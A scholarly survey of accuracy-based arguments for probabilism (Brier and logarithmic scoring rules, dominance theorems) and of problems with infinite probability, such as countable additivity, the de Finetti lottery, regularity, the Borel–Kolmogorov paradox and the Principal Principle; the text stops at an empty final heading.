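The betting arguments don't settle whether incoherent credences are a fault in someone's beliefs or only a risk to her money. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) tried to settle this by judging credences by their accuracy, or how close they are to the truth. He argued that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the truth turns out to be.

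The idea comes from a game that de Finetti and Savage devised to reveal people's credences. A player receives a dollar, reports a number for each of several propositions, and pays back a penalty that depends on the squared distances between her numbers and the truth. If the penalty is the average squared distance, a player who reports 0.6 for A and 0.2 for not-A pays 10 cents if A is true and 50 cents if it is false. Reporting 0.7 and 0.3 would have lowered these penalties to 9 and 49 cents. Joyce kept this calculation but treated the penalty as a measure of how inaccurate a person's beliefs are.

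### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. The Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for rating weather forecasts, is the squared distance between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A credence of x therefore gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false, and the penalties for several propositions are added together. The logarithmic score is −ln x if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

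The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat confident errors. Someone with a credence of 0.01 in an event that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. With a credence of 0.0001, her Brier penalty is just under the maximum of 1. Her logarithmic penalty is 9.2, and it would be infinite if her credence were 0.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a coherent person always expects a lower penalty from her own credences than from any others. Suppose her credence in A is p. The Brier penalty she expects from a credence of x is

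p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on x, and (x − p)² is lowest when x = p. If p is 0.6, she expects a penalty of 0.24 from 0.6 and 0.2425 from 0.65. For the logarithmic score, the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to x is −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), which is negative below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at x = p.

Absolute distance, which is 1 − x if the proposition is true and x if it is false, looks like an equally natural measure. But the expected penalty is then

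p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

Suppose a person with credence p in a claim is penalized by the distance between the credence x she states and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Her expected penalty is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x. When p is above 1/2, this falls steadily as x rises, so she expects to do best by stating certainty. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the problem with a credence of 0.6. Her expected penalty is 0.48 if she states 0.6 and 0.47 if she states 0.65. By the formula, it is only 0.40 if she states certainty.

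Absolute distance can even favour incoherent credences. Suppose exactly one of three runners will win a race. Someone with a credence of 1/3 in each gets an absolute penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whoever wins. Someone with a credence of 0 in each gets a penalty of only 1, although her credences imply that nobody will win. The Brier score favours the coherent credences, giving them a penalty of 2/3 and the incoherent ones a penalty of 1. The accuracy argument for probabilism therefore needs a reason to reject absolute distance.

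### The dominance theorem

The person with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A receives a higher Brier penalty than she would with the nearest coherent credences, whether A is true or false.

| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.1525 | 1.0525 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The difference is 0.00125 in both cases, and de Finetti's geometrical picture of credences explains why. Her Brier penalty is the squared distance from (0.75, 0.30) to (1, 0) if A is true, and to (0, 1) if A is false. Coherent credences lie on the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearest point on that line to her credences is (0.725, 0.275), so the segment joining it to her credences is perpendicular to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, her penalty in either case is the penalty for (0.725, 0.275) plus the squared length of the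 segment, which is 0.025² + 0.025² = 0.00125.

The argument extends to any finite number of propositions. A possible world is then a list of ones and zeros, one for each proposition, and the coherent credences are again the weighted averages of the worlds. Every incoherent point has a nearest coherent point. At that coherent point, the lines to the incoherent point and to any world form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a short step towards that world would lead to a coherent point even nearer to the incoherent point. Every world is therefore closer to the nearest coherent point than to the incoherent one.

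De Finetti proved this for squared distances. Predd and colleagues proved it for every continuous, strictly proper score whose penalties add up over a finite list of propositions. The theorem has two parts:

1. For any incoherent credences, some coherent credences have a lower penalty in every possible case.
2. For any coherent credences, no other credences have a penalty at least as low in every possible case.

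The proof of the first part generalizes the idea of distance. For any strictly proper score, the penalty that a person with credence x expects from her own credence, with a minus sign in front, gives a curve that bends upwards. For the Brier score the curve is x² − x. The height of the curve above its tangent at x, measured at the truth value (1 or 0), equals the penalty for x, apart from a term that does not depend on x. With the Brier score this height is the squared distance between x and the truth value. With other scores it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but an inequality like Pythagoras's theorem still holds, so the nearest coherent point by this measure dominates the incoherent one. For the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent credence in A in our example is about 0.726 instead of 0.725.

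The second part follows from strict propriety alone. If some other credences had a penalty no higher than a coherent person's in every case, she would expect them to do at least as well as her own, and strict propriety rules that out.

Later proofs assume less about the score. Pruss (2021) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that the penalty does not have to be a sum over separate propositions. Richard Pettigrew announced this result with a flawed proof, and Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss found correct ones. Pruss then worked out how much continuity the theorem requires.

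His example of a discontinuous score for two outcomes shows why the result requires some continuity. The score awards points for accuracy. A coherent person who thinks the first outcome at least as probable as the second gets between 1.71 and 2 points if the first happens, but at most 0.71 if the second does. These numbers are reversed for a coherent person who thinks the second more probable. The score is strictly proper, and it remains so if we award some incoherent credences 1.2 points whichever outcome happens. No coherent credences dominate those, since each gets at most 0.71 in one of the two cases.

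Pruss proved that, if all scores are finite, the theorem holds if and only if the score leaves no gap of this kind. Some discontinuous scores meet this condition, such as the Brier score with an extra, possibly infinite, penalty for having a credence of 0 in the outcome that occurs. Pruss does not recommend this score in general, but he sees a reason for it, since conditionalizing on evidence that had a positive credence can never raise a credence of 0.

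### From the theorem to probabilism

Deriving probabilism from the theorem requires three philosophical premises: that accuracy is what makes credences good, that the right measure of inaccuracy is continuous and strictly proper, and that it is irrational to have credences that others dominate.

To support the first premise, Joyce distinguishes guesses from estimates. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is either right or wrong, whereas an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, so 3.27 can be a good estimate even though it cannot be exactly right. For Joyce, a credence is an estimate of a truth value, where truth is 1 and falsehood is 0. He therefore thinks a rational person should aim for credences close to the truth, just as she should aim for true beliefs.

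*Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* starts from veritism, the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value. A critic may object that we also value coherence and fit with the evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Pettigrew replies that both derive their value from accuracy. Incoherence is bad because it guarantees needless inaccuracy, and there are accuracy arguments for conditionalization and for principles about evidence. This reply defends a premise of the argument for probabilism by citing that argument. Pettigrew denies that this is circular, because the defence uses only the claim that if veritism is true, so is probabilism, which a critic of veritism can accept.

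Graham Oddie argues that strictly proper scores miss the value we place on closeness to the truth. Suppose one person is certain that Suriname's flag, which has one star, has two, and another splits her credence equally between two and three. The Brier score penalizes the first person more (2 against 1.5), although her answer is only one star out and the second person gives half her credence to an answer that is two stars out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), scores that agree with Oddie about this case go wrong about closeness to the truth in other cases.

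The second premise is the hardest to defend. In 1998 Joyce proposed several conditions on a measure of inaccuracy, including that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. He argued that if a change does not improve accuracy, a further equal change in the same direction should not improve it either. Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that this argument supports only a weaker condition, that the halfway set is no more inaccurate than the other two. Absolute distance satisfies the weaker condition, and the theorem does not follow from that condition.

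In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce conceded that his conditions were not all well justified and were stronger than necessary. He considered strict propriety directly, adapting an argument by Allan Gibbard. Suppose a score led someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face of a fair die to expect other credences to be more accurate. Her credences would then give her a reason not to rely on them, much as if she asserted "it is raining, but I do not believe it". Since her credences are clearly rational, the score must be at fault. On a stronger version of the argument, any coherent credences could match the known chances and so be the only rational response to some evidence. A score that ranked other credences as equally good would wrongly permit switching to them.

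Hájek replied that not all coherent credences could be chances, since claims about chance may not themselves have chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia extends his point to ethical claims and adds a worse problem. Suppose a mischievous god tells someone that certain incoherent credences are the only rational response to her evidence. If she should adopt them, the same reasoning implies that no legitimate score lets other credences dominate them. The natural reply, that only coherent credences can be the rational response, assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

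Other defences of strict propriety avoid this problem. Robert Williams and Pettigrew ask which single credence would be best for someone who must have the same credence in every proposition on a list. They say it should be the proportion of the propositions that are true, so 2/3 if two out of three are true. If x is the shared credence, the total Brier penalty in that case, 2(1 − x)² + x², is lowest at x = 2/3, whereas the total absolute penalty, 2(1 − x) + x, is lowest at x = 1. If penalties are continuous and additive, the scores that meet this requirement are exactly the strictly proper ones.

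Ben Levinstein, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish, derives the scores from decisions. Suppose a person is offered tickets that pay $1 if A is true, at every price from 0 to $1, and buys those that cost less than her credence x in A. If A is true, she misses the tickets priced above x, and her average loss compared with someone who knew the truth is (1 − x)²/2. If A is false, her average loss is x²/2. These losses are half the Brier score. Other ways of averaging over decisions give other strictly proper scores. The derivation gives a reason to care about the score, but it makes the value of accuracy practical, which Joyce had hoped to avoid.

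The third premise seems the safest, but it needs a qualification. If someone could have any whole number of dollars just by naming it, whatever number she named would be dominated by a higher one, yet that alone would not make her choice irrational. Pettigrew therefore counts an option as irrational only if it is dominated by an option that is not itself dominated. The second part of the theorem guarantees that coherent credences are not themselves dominated.

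### Which coherent credences to adopt

Different strictly proper scores may favour different replacements for the same incoherent credences. Aaron Bronfman first raised this objection in unpublished work. Suppose the person with credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A cares nine times as much about accuracy on A as on not-A, and her Brier score is weighted accordingly. Coherent credences then dominate hers only if the credence in A is about 0.745. If the weights are reversed, it must be about 0.705. No credences, coherent or incoherent, dominate hers on both scores. If she moves to 0.745 and A is false, she does better by the first score and worse by the second. If both scores are legitimate and she has no reason to choose between them, it seems reasonable for her to keep her credences.

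One reply is that there is only one correct score. Leitgeb and Pettigrew gave conditions in 2010 that single out the Brier score, but they assumed without argument that inaccuracy depends on ordinary straight-line distance. Another reply is that each person may have her own weights, so that her own score determines which credences dominate hers. This doesn't help someone whose standards of accuracy are vague. She knows that however her standards are made precise, some coherent credences beat hers, but there may be no single set of credences that beats hers on every precise version.

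Levinstein notes that the weights may also depend on what happens. For example, propositions about a stranger's happiness matter much more to someone who goes on to fall in love with that stranger. If the weights vary like this, the score is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails. A defender of the argument has to say that a measure of accuracy should not depend on how much a proposition matters.

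### Accuracy and evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued in 2012 that accuracy can conflict with the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some other pairs of credences dominate hers, meaning that they are more accurate however the coin lands, but none of them include a credence of 0.7 in heads. If she keeps 0.7 and lowers her credence in tails, her credences become more accurate if the coin lands heads but less accurate if it lands tails. She can only be sure of an improvement by giving up the one credence that matches her evidence.

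The argument that her credence in tails should be 0.3, because evidence about heads is also evidence about tails, assumes that evidential support obeys the probability rules. Joyce and Pettigrew reply that accuracy, properly applied, supports the credences that fit the evidence. Given the known chances, her credences have an expected Brier penalty of 0.51. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, have an expected penalty of 0.465, and credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have the lowest possible, 0.42.

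This reply relies on the further principle that known chances should guide the assessment of credences. Meacham, in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?*, objects that such principles refer to the person's evidence, so they may not rest on the value of accuracy alone. He also argues that the dominance principles in Pettigrew's arguments are plausible separately but not together. The reply does explain why she should have credences of 0.7 and 0.3, but it does so by appealing to chances. Adopting those credences would not guarantee a gain in accuracy, because her original credences are more accurate if the coin lands tails.

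### Credences that affect their own truth

Dominance reasoning is unreliable when the choice affects the outcome. A student may reason that she will be happier not having revised, whether she passes or fails, but revising makes her more likely to pass. Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie pointed out in 2013 that credences can also affect the truth of the propositions they are about.

Suppose a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he makes X true. Otherwise, he makes X false if your credence in X is above 0.5 and true if it is 0.5 or below. With credences of 0.8 and 0.1, your Brier penalty is 0.05. The coherent credences 0.85 and 0.15 dominate these, since their penalty is lower whether X is true or false. But if you adopt them, the mind-reader makes X false and your penalty is 1.445. Any coherent credences would give you a penalty of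 at least 0.5.

Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the incoherent credences are rational here and limit the dominance principle to cases where credences do not affect the facts. Jason Konek and Levinstein apply the principle to credences in every case. On their view, actions aim to change the world while beliefs aim to fit it, so a person should not choose credences for their effects. Caie instead takes such cases as a reason to reject the accuracy argument. Joyce and Pettigrew's reply means that probabilism has exceptions, but they are rare, since most people's credences about things like the weather or the age of the universe don't affect those things.

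### Fewer propositions and infinitely many

The theorem compares credences about the same propositions. Jennifer Carr asked in 2015 what happens if we also compare people who have opinions about different propositions. Someone with credences of 0.5 in both X and not-X has a Brier penalty of 0.5 whether or not X is true. If she had no opinion about not-X, her penalty would be 0.25. Averaging the penalties removes this advantage of having fewer opinions, but then she does best by being certain of a logical truth and having no other opinions, which gives a penalty of zero. The argument therefore shows at most which credences to have about a given set of propositions. Accuracy as these scores measure it cannot explain why anyone should have opinions about many propositions.

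With infinitely many propositions, the total penalty can be infinite. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads on each toss of an endless series has a Brier penalty of 0.25 per toss, and someone with a credence of 0.6 has at least 0.16, so both totals are infinite. One way to keep the total finite is to give the propositions shrinking weights, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Sean Walsh extended the Brier score to countably infinite lists of propositions, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and showed that incoherent credences are still dominated and coherent ones are not. Mikayla Kelley and Nielsen have generalized his result to other scores and other kinds of infinite sets.

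In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) instead count infinitely many forecasts as coherent if no finite group of them has a rival group that scores better by some fixed margin in every case. For a large class of strictly proper scores, this test agrees with de Finetti's test for a sure loss from finitely many bets. But it is weak enough to be passed by someone who is certain that one ticket in an infinite lottery will win, yet has a credence of 0 in each particular ticket winning.

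## Infinitely many possibilities and credences of zero

The probability axioms give a rule for adding credences in two incompatible propositions, and the rule extends to any finite number of them. But many questions have infinitely many possible answers. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads may need any number of tosses, and the coin's chance of landing heads may be any number from 0 to 1.

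Countable additivity extends the addition rule to infinite lists of propositions. If A1, A2, A3 and so on are mutually incompatible, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. With a fair coin, the credence that the first head comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is the credence that a head eventually comes. Andrei Kolmogorov included an equivalent axiom in his 1933 foundations of probability theory. Mathematicians use it to prove the strong law of large numbers, and Bayesians use it to prove theorems about how people with different priors come to agree.

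### A fair lottery over the positive integers

De Finetti refused to make countable additivity a general requirement. He imagined a lottery with one ticket for every positive integer and exactly one winner, and a person who has no reason to think any ticket more likely to win than any other. She cannot have the same positive credence in every ticket winning. If it were 0.001, her credence that one of the first 1,001 tickets will win would exceed 1. Her credence in each ticket winning must therefore be 0, although she is certain that some ticket will win. Finite additivity allows this, but countable additivity rules it out because it requires her credence that some ticket will win to equal the sum of her credences in the individual tickets, which is 0.

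To obey countable additivity, she would have to favour a few tickets heavily. For example, if her credence in ticket n is 1/2ⁿ, the first ten tickets get about 99.9 percent of her credence. De Finetti found it strange that a purely formal axiom should force such a bias on someone whose evidence favours no ticket.

She is vulnerable to a Dutch book. Since her credence in each ticket is 0, she should consider $0 a fair price for a promise to pay $1 if that ticket wins. A bookmaker who obtains this promise for every ticket will collect $1 from her whichever ticket wins. She may reply that she has no reason to make a promise that can only cost her money. The bookmaker can offer a small payment for each promise, as Easwaran explains in *Why Countable Additivity?*, using an idea of Brian Skyrms. If he pays a third of a dollar for the promise on ticket 1, a ninth for ticket 2, a twenty-seventh for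 ticket 3 and so on, every trade is favourable by her own credences, but she collects only 50 cents in total and still pays out $1.

This method does not work against someone who spreads her credence evenly over a coin's possible chances of landing heads. There are uncountably many of these, so no list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on could include them all. Uncountably many positive payments add up to an infinite sum, so the bookmaker would lose. Easwaran concludes that the argument supports countable additivity and nothing stronger.

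De Finetti knew about the infinite book and did not think it revealed a fault. No finite part of it guarantees a loss, since after a million promises she is still certain none of them will cost her anything. He therefore required only that no finite set of bets be sure to lose. The Dutch book arguments for the ordinary axioms need the package principle for at most three bets at a time, and he thought extending it to infinitely many bets begged the question.

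Vann McGee gave a further reason for distrust in 1999, using an endless series of bets on a fair coin. The table shows what the first four bets pay, in pounds, depending on when the first tails comes up.

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | 0 |
| Total of all bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

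Each bet has an expected value of £1. For instance, the second is worth −4 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/4 = 1. Yet someone who accepts the whole series loses £1 whatever happens, even if her credences are countably additive. If a sure loss from infinitely many bets showed that credences were irrational, ordinary credences about a fair coin would be irrational too.

Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, replies that McGee's stakes grow without limit, whereas the lottery bets never put more than a dollar at risk. He cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which says that an infinite book whose running totals stay within a fixed limit can be made against someone if and only if their credences are not countably additive. Lopez-Wild defends the limit by pointing out that no real bettor has unlimited money. But no real bettor can settle infinitely many bets either, so realism is a poor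 reason to rule out unlimited money while allowing infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases.

Someone with finitely many hypotheses can ignore this dispute, because finite and countable additivity make the same demands on her.

### Conglomerability

The infinite lottery also raises a problem that doesn't involve betting. A partition is a set of possibilities, called cells, exactly one of which is true. Conglomerability requires a person's credence in a proposition to lie within the range of her credences in it conditional on each cell. For example, if her credence in rain would be 0.8 whatever the barometer showed, it should be 0.8 now.

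With finitely many cells, coherent credences meet this requirement automatically, because the credence in rain is an average of the credences conditional on the cells, weighted by the credences in the cells. Countable additivity makes the same calculation work for countably many cells. In de Finetti's lottery, however, all the weights are 0, so the credence in rain can't be calculated this way.

Suppose Ann and Bob each draw a ticket from such a lottery. If Ann's number is 7, Bob's number is larger unless it is one of the first seven, which has credence 0. So conditional on Ann's number being 7, the credence that Bob's is larger is 1. The same is true of any other number Ann might draw, so conglomerability requires an unconditional credence of 1 that Bob's number is larger. The same reasoning about Bob's number requires a credence of 1 that Ann's is larger. No credence satisfies both demands,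 and Pruss (2015) notes that the natural credence, by symmetry, is about 1/2. An onlooker knows in advance that she will become certain that Bob's number is larger if she looks at Ann's ticket first, and certain that Ann's is larger if she looks at Bob's first.

This problem does not arise in a finite lottery. With 100 tickets, the credence that Bob's number is larger than Ann's is 0.9 if Ann draws 10 and 0.1 if she draws 90. Its average over all of Ann's possible numbers is 0.495, which equals the credence before the draw.

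The mathematician Lester Dubins told de Finetti about a similar case. A machine displays a positive integer. Someone has a credence of 1/2 that it draws the number from a fair infinite lottery, and 1/2 that it tosses a fair coin until heads comes up and displays the number of tosses. If it displays 12, which has probability 0 on the lottery hypothesis and 1/4096 on the coin hypothesis, then by Bayes's theorem she becomes certain of the coin. Any other number would have the same effect, so she knows in advance that she will become certain of the coin, even though her credence in it is still 1/2.

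De Finetti regarded such results as surprises that people get used to when they move from the finite to the infinite. He also suggested betting on the coin if the machine's number is no higher than some limit, and on the lottery if it is higher. With a limit of 10, her prior credence that this rule errs is 1/2 × 1/1024, or about 0.0005, which is her credence that the machine uses the coin and needs more than ten tosses. Conditionalization makes her bet on the coin whatever the number, and her prior credence that this bet is wrong is 1/2. De Finetti's answer shows how to win the bets, but it also shows that she should expect conditionalization to mislead her, which is hard for a Bayesian to accept.

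In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), Howson sided with de Finetti against countable additivity. In *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), published after his death, he still does not insist on countable additivity but rejects the lottery. He proposes a weaker rule, on which someone who is certain of each proposition in a countable list should be certain that they are all true. A person facing the lottery is certain of each ticket that it will lose, so the rule would make her certain that every ticket will lose. The rule also settles Dubins's case. The person in that case is certain, for each number, that if the machine displays it, the machine uses the coin. Together these claims imply that the machine uses the coin, so the rule requires her prior credence in the coin to be 1.

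Howson's rule is attractive because someone who is certain of every premise of a valid deduction should be certain of its conclusion. But the rule cannot hold for every infinite list of premises. Someone whose credence is spread evenly over a coin's possible biases is certain of each exact bias that it is not the true one, though one of them is. Howson accepts this and limits his rule to countable lists, on the ground that nobody measures an exact real number. A defender of the lottery can say that certainty already fails to carry over from premises to conclusion when the list is countable.

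Easwaran argues that if two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, the tickets cannot all be more likely to win in one lottery than in the other. De Finetti's lottery violates this principle, because each number n has probability 0 in it and 1/2ⁿ in the coin-tossing lottery. *Conglomerability, disintegrability and the comparative principle* proves that the principle is strictly stronger than conglomerability, so it should do little to persuade those who already accept violations of conglomerability.

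Another option is to give every ticket a weight of 1 and let the total be infinite, as statisticians do with improper priors. Pruss (2026) observes that conditionalization then becomes very simple, since it only removes the excluded tickets. But the method does not solve Dubins's case, because the lottery hypothesis would have infinite total weight and the coin hypothesis finite weight, so they could not start with equal weight.

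Rejecting the lottery seems the better choice, since it preserves both conglomerability over countable partitions and trust in conditionalization. But it means that a person cannot give equal credence to each of the lottery's infinitely many tickets. Bartha (2004), in *Countable additivity and the de Finetti lottery*, prefers to allow the lottery as an exception to countable additivity, and argues that the principle's main applications survive.

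### Regularity and infinitesimals

Countable additivity does not rule out all credences of 0. Regularity requires a credence above 0 in every logically consistent proposition. One reason for it is that conditionalization can never raise a credence of 0, so a person who starts at 0 can never learn that she was wrong. Another is that a person with a credence of 0 in a possible event is open to a weak Dutch book, a set of bets on which she cannot gain and might lose. For example, she will agree to pay $1 if the event happens and ask nothing in return.

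Regularity conflicts with conditionalization, which reduces the credence in whatever the evidence rules out to 0. Defenders of regularity can switch to Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, on which experience need not make anything certain. A coin of unknown bias is a harder case for them. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over the possible biases, so that her credence in any interval equals its length. Her credence that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.02, and her credence that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501 is 0.002. Her credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0, because a single point has length 0. It would stay at 0 even after a million tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, although by then her credence would be concentrated near 0.5.

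A different prior can change which biases get credence 0, but it can't avoid giving some of them 0. At most nine incompatible propositions can each have a credence above 1/10, at most 99 a credence above 1/100, and so on. A coherent prior can therefore give positive credence to at most countably many biases, and since there are uncountably many possible biases, it gives most of them 0.

David Lewis proposed in 1980 that such credences should be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians have number systems in which infinitesimals obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. But they help little with the infinite lottery. If each ticket has the same infinitesimal credence, the credence that Bob's number is larger than Ann's 7 is less than 1 by only seven times that infinitesimal, so the onlooker can still foresee being almost certain of opposite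 things.

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that even a single infinite series of coin tosses rules out infinitesimal credences. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin every second for ever, starting now. Let x be the credence that every toss lands heads, and y the credence that every toss after the first does. The first toss is independent of the others, so x = y/2. Now suppose a friend starts tossing her own fair coin in the same way one second later. An endless run of heads on her coin is just like one on the original coin, except that it starts a second later, so it should have credence x. It is also just like an endless run of heads on the original coin after its first toss, since the two coins then land at the same moments, so it should have credence y. Therefore x = y, which gives x = x/2. The only solution is 0, because no positive number, infinitesimal or not, is half of itself.

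A defender of regularity has to deny that physically identical runs of tosses deserve the same credence. She can say that "every toss lands heads" is a stronger claim than "every toss after the first lands heads", so it should have a lower credence, and her credence that the friend's run lands all heads cannot equal both. But then that credence depends on which of the two physically identical runs she compares it with, and nothing about the coins gives her a reason to choose one over the other. This makes infinitesimals an unattractive way to save regularity.

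A more modest view keeps the credence of 0 but allows a person to be more confident that a coin is exactly fair than that a contradiction is true. Williamson's argument threatens this view too. If someone is as confident that every toss lands heads as she is that every toss after the first does, then the possibility of tails followed by endless heads adds nothing to her confidence, just as a contradiction would add nothing. The view also needs a way to rank propositions with credence 0. De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran have suggested using conditional credences and entailment between propositions, but *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (Thong 2023) offers a counterexample to all three proposals.

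With finitely many hypotheses, regularity is easy to satisfy, since a person can give each some positive credence. Even someone who considers every possible bias of a coin can give "exactly fair" a credence of, say, 1/2 and spread the rest evenly over the other biases. She should do something like this if she wants evidence to be able to support exact fairness.

### Conditional credences when the condition has credence zero

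Given that a coin is exactly fair, the credence that it will land heads is surely 1/2. But if the credence that it is exactly fair is 0, the ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Bayesian statisticians constantly use likelihoods conditional on an exact value, so they need another account of these likelihoods. If the credence in exact fairness were infinitesimal instead of 0, the ratio formula would work, because half of an infinitesimal divided by that infinitesimal is 1/2, but this solution faces the usual problems with infinitesimals.

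Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi reversed the usual order and took conditional credences as basic. On this approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, two axioms govern them. Credences conditional on any consistent proposition must obey the probability axioms and give that proposition itself a credence of 1. And for any A, B and C such that B and C can both be true,

Cr(A and B | C) = Cr(A | B and C) × Cr(B | C)

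If conditional credences are taken as basic, a plain credence is a credence conditional on a logical truth. When C is a logical truth, the multiplication rule Cr(A and B | C) = Cr(A | B and C) × Cr(B | C) becomes Cr(A and B) = Cr(A | B) × Cr(B), which gives the ratio formula if Cr(B) is above 0. If Cr(B) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever the value of Cr(A | B). The rule therefore allows a credence of 1/2 in heads given that a coin is exactly fair, even if exact fairness has credence 0. It doesn't require that value, which has to come from a further principle linking credence to chance.

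Kolmogorov instead approached the zero-credence proposition through a series of less specific ones. If the prior is uniform, the credence in heads is 1/2 given that the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6, between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower range centered on 0.5. The ratio formula applies at each stage, and the limit is 1/2. This explains why the conditional credence is 1/2 instead of just permitting that value. But different series may have different limits.

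### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose a meteorite is equally likely to hit any part of a perfectly spherical planet. Someone learns that it landed on the great circle formed by the meridians at longitudes 0 and 180 degrees. How confident should she be that it landed within 30 degrees of the equator?

One answer comes from a thin strip of constant width along the circle. Equal lengths of the strip have equal areas, and the parts of the circle within 30 degrees of the equator make up 120 of its 360 degrees, so the credence approaches 1/3 as the strip narrows. Another answer comes from thin wedges that shrink to the same circle, one around each of its two meridians. Each wedge is widest at the equator and narrows to a point at the poles. Exactly half of its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, however thin it is, so the limit is 1/2.

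Kolmogorov concluded that a credence conditional on a proposition of credence 0 makes sense only relative to a way of approaching that proposition. This seems less odd when we consider how the person could have learned where the meteorite fell. An instrument that measures longitude with a small error would leave her with the wedges and a credence of 1/2. A cable along the circle that detects anything landing within a metre of it would leave her with the strip and a credence of 1/3. She learns different things in the two cases, though people might describe both as learning that the meteorite landed on the circle.

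On the approach of Popper and Rényi, her credence conditional on the circle is a single number, and the natural choice is 1/3 because all great circles are alike. But then her credence is 1/3 conditional on each great circle through the poles and 1/2 before she learns anything, because half the planet's surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator. These circles cover the planet and meet only at the poles, so conglomerability fails although her credences are countably additive. De Finetti cited the paradox as a reason not to demand conglomerability everywhere. Kolmogorov's approach preserves conglomerability across the circles by giving 1/2 for each, but the credence conditional on a great circle then depends on which family of circles it is grouped with.

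The paradox never arises when a person's evidence has positive credence, as the result of any actual measurement with a margin of error does, because the ratio formula then gives her one answer. The choice between strip and wedge matters only when she replaces that evidence with an exact value for convenience, and then she should use the limit that matches how she made the measurement.

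## Setting a prior from known chances or from experts

Someone who is certain that a coin is fair, and knows nothing else about the next toss, should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. The probability axioms do not require this. She could coherently be certain that the chance of heads is 1/2 and still have a credence of 0.9 in heads. Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, proposed the missing rule and named it the Principal Principle, because he thought it captured all we know about chance. If Cr is a reasonable initial credence function and E is any admissible evidence compatible with the chance claim, then

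Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x

A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In one of Lewis's examples, someone has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 0.22 that it is 35 percent and 0.51 that it is 80 percent. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

### Admissible evidence

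Evidence is admissible if it affects a person's credence in an outcome only by affecting her credences about the outcome's chance. Suppose she is certain that a coin is fair, then learns that it is lopsided and landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. This should normally make her doubt that it is fair. But if she remains certain, her credence in heads should stay at 1/2.

A witness's report after the toss is inadmissible because it bears directly on the outcome. If the witness is right 95 percent of the time and reports heads, Bayes's theorem gives a person who hears the report a credence of 0.95 in heads, although she is still certain that the chance just before the toss was 1/2. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) explains that this is also why the Principal Principle governs initial credences, the ones a person has before any evidence. Her credences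 after the report already include inadmissible evidence, so they need not match the chance.

Lewis had no definition of admissibility, but he suggested that facts about history up to the time of the chance are generally admissible, as are facts about how chances depend on history. A fact about a later chance may be inadmissible. In his example, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00, chooses her turns by tossing a coin and has a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. The fact that her chance will have fallen to 26 percent by 11:30 is inadmissible at 11:00, because it implies that her first turns will go badly. Lewis acknowledged that even facts about the past could be inadmissible if there were seers or time travellers.

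Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, objects that the content of the principle depends on which evidence is admissible, and that there is no agreement about this. The objection matters less for ordinary experiments, where nobody has information about the result in advance.

### Shared likelihoods

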